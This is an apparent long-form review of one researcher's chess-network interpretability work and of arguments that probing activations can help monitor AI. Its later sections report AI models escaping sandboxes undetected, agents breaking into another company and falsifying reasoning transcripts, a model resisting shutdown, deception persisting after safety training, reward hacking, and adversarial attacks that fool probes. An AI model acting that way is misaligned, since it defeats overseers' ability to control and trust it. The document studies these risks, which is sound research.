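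The experiment depended heavily on the choice of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a weaker Leela network could solve, since simple pattern matching might be enough to solve them. They also removed the puzzles that the main network got wrong, which left 22,500. They then used the weaker network to help choose how to alter each position. A suitable alteration changes a single detail of the board and strongly affects the main network's move but has little effect on the weaker network's.

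They then patched one square in one layer at a time. In the example, the altered square mattered most in early layers, h4 in middle layers and g6 in late layers, as if information passed from the future rook move to the present knight move. The pattern held across the set. Patching the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role lowered the log odds by 0.55.

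Two further experiments traced how the information moves through the network. One attention head in layer 12 often carries it from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting the head's attention weight between those two squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, including 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the rook heads from taking information from the rook's destination. They did the same for knights and bishops. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. Blocking the heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect.

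They also trained a probe to predict the third move from the network's activations. It identified the destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The probe is slightly more complex than a linear one because it compares the activations of two squares, much as the head in layer 12 does.

These results are strong evidence that information about a future move influences the present one, but they come from unusual positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects are weaker in the other puzzles. A reader commenting on Jenner's post about the study suggested that the network may instead have learned to recognise whole combinations, such as a knight sacrifice on g6 with a rook ready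 to reach the h-file. Such a pattern would also make h4 important, so patching can't easily separate the two explanations. Jenner claims only that the network looks ahead along one line, and distinguishes this from search, which would compare several.

A follow-up, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025), uses patching on puzzles grouped by move pattern. It finds that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. The behaviour varies greatly with the type of position, which fits the weaker effects that Jenner and colleagues saw outside sacrifices.

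In a draft post from December 2024, Poupart planned to reproduce the original study in lczerolens and extend it to other networks. The draft explains the methods clearly and describes the mechanism behind the look-ahead as "still fuzzy". Poupart has also converted the study's network into a form that lczerolens can load. But the sections on attention patterns, probing, patching and other networks all read "Empty for now", so the draft adds no evidence for or against look-ahead.

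### TDHook and networks with several outputs

Patching is expensive. Testing 64 squares in 15 layers takes 960 runs for one position, before any separate tests of attention heads. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, by multiplying the change in each activation by the output's gradient:

$$\text{effect} \approx (h_{\text{altered}} - h_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{output}}{\partial h}$$

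Attribution patching takes two forward runs and one backward run, however many activations are tested. It combines an attribution method with an intervention, and Poupart built TDHook partly to make such combinations easy. In a test on GPT-2, Poupart compared several versions of attribution patching with activation patching, and only the versions closely related to the gradient gave similar results.

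The other reason for TDHook is that many networks have more than one output. A researcher studying Leela has to choose whether a heatmap should explain a move's score, the chance of winning or something else. In other reinforcement-learning systems, the policy and the value come from separate networks. TDHook stores inputs, outputs, activations and attributions in named collections, so a researcher can select any of them in the same way. It includes 13 methods for attribution, 8 for reading or changing activations and 6 that work on a network's weights.

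Poupart tested TDHook by reproducing the introductory examples of four rival packages, with more than a hundred variations in settings such as batch size. TDHook was up to twice as fast as Captum, the most widely used PyTorch package, at integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The gain applies to tasks with several outputs, because Captum computes gradients for one number at a time. Captum uses memory more efficiently and offers more attribution methods. TDHook takes up about half as much disk space as TransformerLens, a package for language models. These savings are useful, but they don't affect whether an explanation is correct.

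The chess example in the TDHook paper uses lczerolens to load Maia-1900, a network in Leela's format that imitates human players. In the example position, Black can force checkmate in two moves. A rook gives check, the white king steps aside, and the rook, protected by a bishop, gives mate. Poupart computed one gradient map for the score of the best move and another for Black's probability of winning.

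- For the move, the rook and the bishop have positive scores and the white king a negative one.
- For the win, the attacking pieces are again positive, but Black's own king and pawn are negative. White's queen is strongly positive, which Poupart attributes to the fact that a black knight can capture it.

The maps differ between outputs, so a heatmap "of the network" means little unless the researcher names the output. The explanations of the colours are less certain, because if the white queen had come out negative, a reader could have explained that just as easily by the danger it poses. Poupart writes that the "predictive power of the saliency is limited" but that it can provide basic insights.

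In an example outside chess with a clearer standard of comparison, Poupart trained an agent to balance a double pendulum and fitted linear probes to predict its action from the activations of its policy network and its separate value network. The policy network's activations predicted the action better, as one would expect. The value network's activations still predicted it better than the raw observations did, except in the last layers, where the probe failed on new data.

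### How widely researchers use the software

Researchers need tools like lczerolens. Jenner's team had no good tools for studying Leela at first and spent significant time building their own. Their code combined similar parts to lczerolens, including nnsight and functions for drawing attention on a board.

Few others seem to have adopted Poupart's lczerolens. An undated Ecosyste.ms snapshot shows 15 stars, 406 downloads in the previous month and no dependent packages or repositories. Poupart had opened all 33 issues and 62 of the 65 pull requests. These counts exclude private notebooks and unpublished projects, but the clearest published use of lczerolens outside its own documentation is the chess example in Poupart's TDHook paper.

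lczerolens, which can load both transformers and the older convolutional networks, had been available for two years when the developer of another library, chessformer_lens, wrote in 2026 that chess transformers still lacked shared, general infrastructure for interpretability. That claim does not account for lczerolens, but it is fairer if it refers to the analysis itself. With lczerolens, a researcher can load almost any Leela network into PyTorch in a few lines, but still has to assemble the patching experiment from other parts. chessformer_lens has an interactive app in which a user can switch off an attention head and see how the preferred move changes, though so far it fully supports only the Maia-3 family of networks.

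## The argument that interpretability can make AI safer, and an experiment that bears on it

Between late 2023 and early 2025, Poupart explained why interpretability should matter for AI safety in a blog post, a PhD proposal and a position paper. The claims became more cautious over time. In the November 2023 post, Poupart was "convinced" that interpretability would be the best tool for monitoring and controlling AI, and warned that near-term problems would make alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) much harder if nobody dealt with them soon. In the PhD proposal, Poupart and Maudet write only that interpretability "could be one of the best tools". The proposal is undated, but it cites work from 2024 and lists Poupart at ENS de Lyon, so it probably predates the doctorate.

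On the About page, Poupart writes that the main worry about AI is misuse, followed by a widening gap between progress in capabilities and in safety. The proposal leaves misuse to ethics and governance, but the failures it covers include jailbreaks, which are usually a form of misuse.

### Why agents that plan are hard to oversee

The proposal starts from the idea that an agent that can plan is useful on long and unfamiliar tasks because it can reach many different situations. For the same reason, nobody can check in advance everything it might do. In chess, for example, each position has about 30 legal moves, so two moves by each side allow about 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences.

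Systems of several agents are harder still to make safe. An attacker can use one language model to manipulate another, and an agent that reads web pages can pick up instructions hidden in them. Poupart and Maudet also worry about deception, which they define as acting to maximise one thing while appearing to aim for another. They cite a study in which language models trained to deceive kept doing so after safety training.

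If behaviour can mislead, an overseer needs other evidence. Poupart and Maudet propose using the model's activations, which carry the information it uses to produce its output. A researcher could find a direction in the activations that tracks whether the model treats a statement as true, then monitor that direction or change it to control the model. This step is the weakest in the argument, because a probe may not read an activation reliably on new kinds of input, even when the activation contains the right information. The chess probes that lost accuracy on Chess960 are an example.

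The proposal treats chess as an unsolved case. Planning in engines such as AlphaZero comes mostly from the tree search, but the studies that Poupart and Maudet cite interpret the network without it, as did Poupart's work on the CSAE. The dynamic concepts in the AlphaZero study are a partial exception, since they draw on the search, but only on a few steps of it. The search is easier to inspect than the network because it records every line it tried and how often. It remains hard to explain why the network's estimates led the search to those lines.

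### Explaining trained models or building readable ones

In the 2025 position paper, Poupart and colleagues defend direct interpretability, the practice of explaining an already trained network without changing its design. The alternative is to build a model that people can understand from the start, such as a decision tree or a concept bottleneck, a network that must first predict named concepts and then decide from those alone. They argue that such designs often reduce performance, scale poorly to many agents and fail to capture emergent behaviour. These designs also don't help anyone who needs to understand an existing model.

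The paper sorts the possible uses of direct interpretability into three groups:

- **Single agents.** A network can get the right answers for the wrong reasons, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language. Researchers can compute relevance heatmaps for many inputs and group similar ones, so that a person only has to inspect a few groups to spot a false cue.
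- **Several agents.** Earlier work changed which goal an agent pursued by adding a direction to its activations. Poupart and colleagues suggest using this to make a swarm more cooperative, or to have its members take turns collecting resources at different sites.
- **Training.** Researchers could probe each agent at successive checkpoints, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero, to see when a capability appears or disappears.

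Poupart and colleagues call these directions speculative and don't test them. They presented the paper in 2025 at two workshops, one at AAMAS, a conference for multi-agent researchers. That audience may explain why several of the proposals, such as choosing which agents should share their experience, would make training more efficient without making the agents safer.

Poupart and colleagues concede that heatmaps and other explanations can create illusions, that the resulting measures often have limited predictive power, and that cause and effect are hard to separate. They also want standard evaluation methods, which are hard to design because nobody has a correct explanation to compare with. The gradients in Poupart's piece-value tutorial ranked a queen below a rook, which any chess player can see is wrong, but an equally wrong explanation of a robot swarm could easily go unnoticed.

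The slides for the paper, *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in MADRL*, list "low predictive power" as a drawback of direct interpretability and "provably safe" as an advantage of models that are readable by design. If that is right, a regulator should prefer a readable model wherever one performs well enough. The case for direct interpretability is then strongest for systems that nobody knows how to build in a readable form, which currently include the most capable ones.

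### Audits without access to the internals

Outsiders can't use interpretability to check an AI company's model unless the company lets them run it. In *FHE for Open Model Audits* (2024), Poupart considers fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which allows one party to compute on another's data without decrypting it. An evaluator could encrypt test questions and have the company run its model on them. The company wouldn't see the questions, so it couldn't train on them. A regulator would approve the test data and issue certificates, which the law would require. For interpretability, Poupart suggests methods that need only inputs and outputs, such as removing part of an input and recording how the prediction changes. Activations make a model easier to copy, so companies guard them more closely than outputs. A company that computed its own explanations could also tamper with them. The scheme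 therefore doesn't use the internal evidence that the PhD proposal relies on. FHE is also slow, and input-output methods often need many runs where an ordinary evaluation needs one. Poupart acknowledges both limits and claims only a beginner's knowledge of FHE.

Other researchers have since built confidential audits with different tools. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on the language model Llama-3.1 inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps the model and the test data secret. In principle, such hardware could also run a probe on the activations without revealing them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes two audits that used privacy software from the organisation OpenMined, including an evaluation of frontier models with the UK AI Safety Institute.

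### Turning a lemon into a tomato

Poupart's most direct test of activations as a safety monitor, published in June 2024, uses images of fruit and vegetables. He and Kerboua did the work as an Apart fellowship project, with Clement Neo and Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier as mentors. They wanted to know what happens inside an image classifier during an adversarial attack, a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice but makes the classifier give a wrong answer.

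They used the fast gradient sign method, which in its simplest form is

$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is its correct label and $L$ measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The gradient shows which way to change each pixel value to make the answer worse, and $\epsilon$ sets the step size. The project set $\epsilon$ to 3, so gradients of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.02 would change three pixel values by +3, −3 and +3. The attack repeats this step and keeps the image within a fixed distance of the original. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker changes the pixel values in the direction that makes that answer more likely.

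The classifiers were built on the image half of CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. The team had 2,579 training images and 336 test images in 36 classes, and two annotators labelled the colours, shapes and backgrounds in them. For every concept and every layer, the team trained a separate linear probe. They then attacked images and recorded what the probes reported at each step:

| Attack | Concept | Layers 0 and 6 | Layer 11 (the last) |
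|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon to tomato | Sphere | No change | Appears |
| Lemon to tomato | Ovaloid | Not reported | Disappears |
| Lemon to banana | Yellow | No change | No change |
| Tomato to lemon | Sphere | Not reported | Disappears |

The attack seems to replace the lemon's shape with the tomato's, but only late in the network. Poupart and Kerboua suggest that a monitor could look for this kind of disagreement between layers. One warning sign would be a concept that is absent in the first layer and fully present in the last. Another would be a concept whose probability rises and then falls to zero. In one attacked image, a concept's probability went from 0.35 in layer 4 to 0.8 in layer 8 and 0 in layer 10.

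The main weakness is the choice of "sphere". On ordinary images, the colour probes worked in every layer, but the sphere probes worked better in later ones. If the layer 0 probe can't reliably detect a sphere, its failure to react to the attack means little. An untouched photo of a tomato might even trigger the first warning sign. Poupart and Kerboua acknowledge that the method makes sense only for simple concepts already present in early layers, and that the late appearance of "sphere" might be an artefact of their labels. A better test would have been to track "red" and "yellow" while a lemon turned into a tomato. The only colour result they describe in detail is for an attack between two yellow fruits, where there was no reason for "yellow" to change.

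They were also "not totally confident" that the probes measured the intended concepts, and more robust probes didn't improve the checks. In pictures of fruit, shape correlates with the type of fruit, so a last-layer probe for "sphere" may partly detect "tomato". They noticed a similar problem with "pulp", which in their data appeared mostly with oranges and lemons. The post doesn't report how many attacks the method catches or how often it raises false alarms. It argues only that the probes take little compute to train and run, and that they could serve as one safeguard among others.

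### How much interpretability helps

The look-ahead study by Jenner and colleagues is among the strongest interpretability results on chess, but Jenner considers it "only mildly useful for AI safety". Jenner doubts that a vague picture of a network's algorithm has any direct use in safety, and expects that probes could often find the relevant parts more easily. Jenner also thinks Leela's network is unlikely to contain anything like the systems that worry safety researchers, which search for ways to achieve an explicit goal that could be swapped for another.

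These objections count more against studying chess algorithms than against monitoring activations. Poupart and Maudet's proposal describes probes for concepts as well established, so they and Jenner agree on that point. Chess can also help researchers develop methods for use elsewhere. Jenner thinks using a weaker network to pick out revealing inputs, as the look-ahead study did, could be useful well beyond chess.

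Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. By July 2025, Nanda had given up that hope and, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, described interpretability as one useful tool among many. Nanda argues that models are too complex for any method to guarantee that one isn't deceptive, but still sees a large role for partial understanding, especially through linear probes, which need little enough computation to run on everything a model does. The interview's summary calls interpretability "one of the best tools in our arsenal", which is close to the wording of Poupart and Maudet's proposal and much weaker than Poupart's 2023 prediction.

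*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) uses the term "pragmatic interpretability" for applying light tools such as probes to specific safety problems without trying to explain the whole network. The fruit experiment is an early attempt at this. The interview summary also reports a much stronger result, in which probes identified harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when a jailbreak got past the model's usual refusals. This directly supports using activations against misuse, Poupart's main concern. But if harmful requests are rare, even a probe this accurate is hard to use alone. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful and the probe is wrong on 0.1% of both harmful and harmless requests. It would catch nearly all of the 100 but also flag about 1,000 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in eleven would be correct.

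Nanda also gives an example in which nobody needed to examine a model's internals. When the model resisted being shut down, a colleague read its written reasoning and found that it was trying to finish its assigned problems. The model stopped resisting when told that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing them.

However, written reasoning is becoming a less dependable source. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitors today are often language models that read an agent's actions and reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical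 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from the AISI tests. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. In the weakest simulated sandboxes, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor had access only to the model's actions. The model refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

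OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable, and mentions activations as another possible source of evidence. The trend resembles a chess engine whose network finds more of the good moves before the search begins. It strengthens Poupart's case for looking inside models, and makes what Leela's network works out in a single pass more relevant to safety than it seemed in 2024. But activations are not yet a substitute for visible reasoning, which AISI says other methods can't fully replace.

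An incident in July 2026 involved several of the risks in Poupart and Maudet's proposal. A large group of AI agents at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that the outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and on the agents' message board. The agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the research group METR evaluated. Henry found no sign in the published reports that anyone had examined the model's activations.

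That is a good reason to want evidence that agents can't simply edit, but it doesn't follow that interpretability would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says its existing monitor for written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day earlier if it had been running. Henry also quotes a December 2025 statement by DeepMind's interpretability team that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long tasks by agents in complex environments.

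Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) is more encouraging for Poupart's side. Goodfire found a clear signal in the activations of models that are cheating to get a high score, and built probes that detect it in real time. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but these probes do the kind of monitoring that Poupart and Maudet had in mind. Such probes would also need testing against deliberate attempts to fool them. In the fruit experiment, an attack on the classifier was enough to make a last-layer probe detect a sphere in a picture of a lemon.
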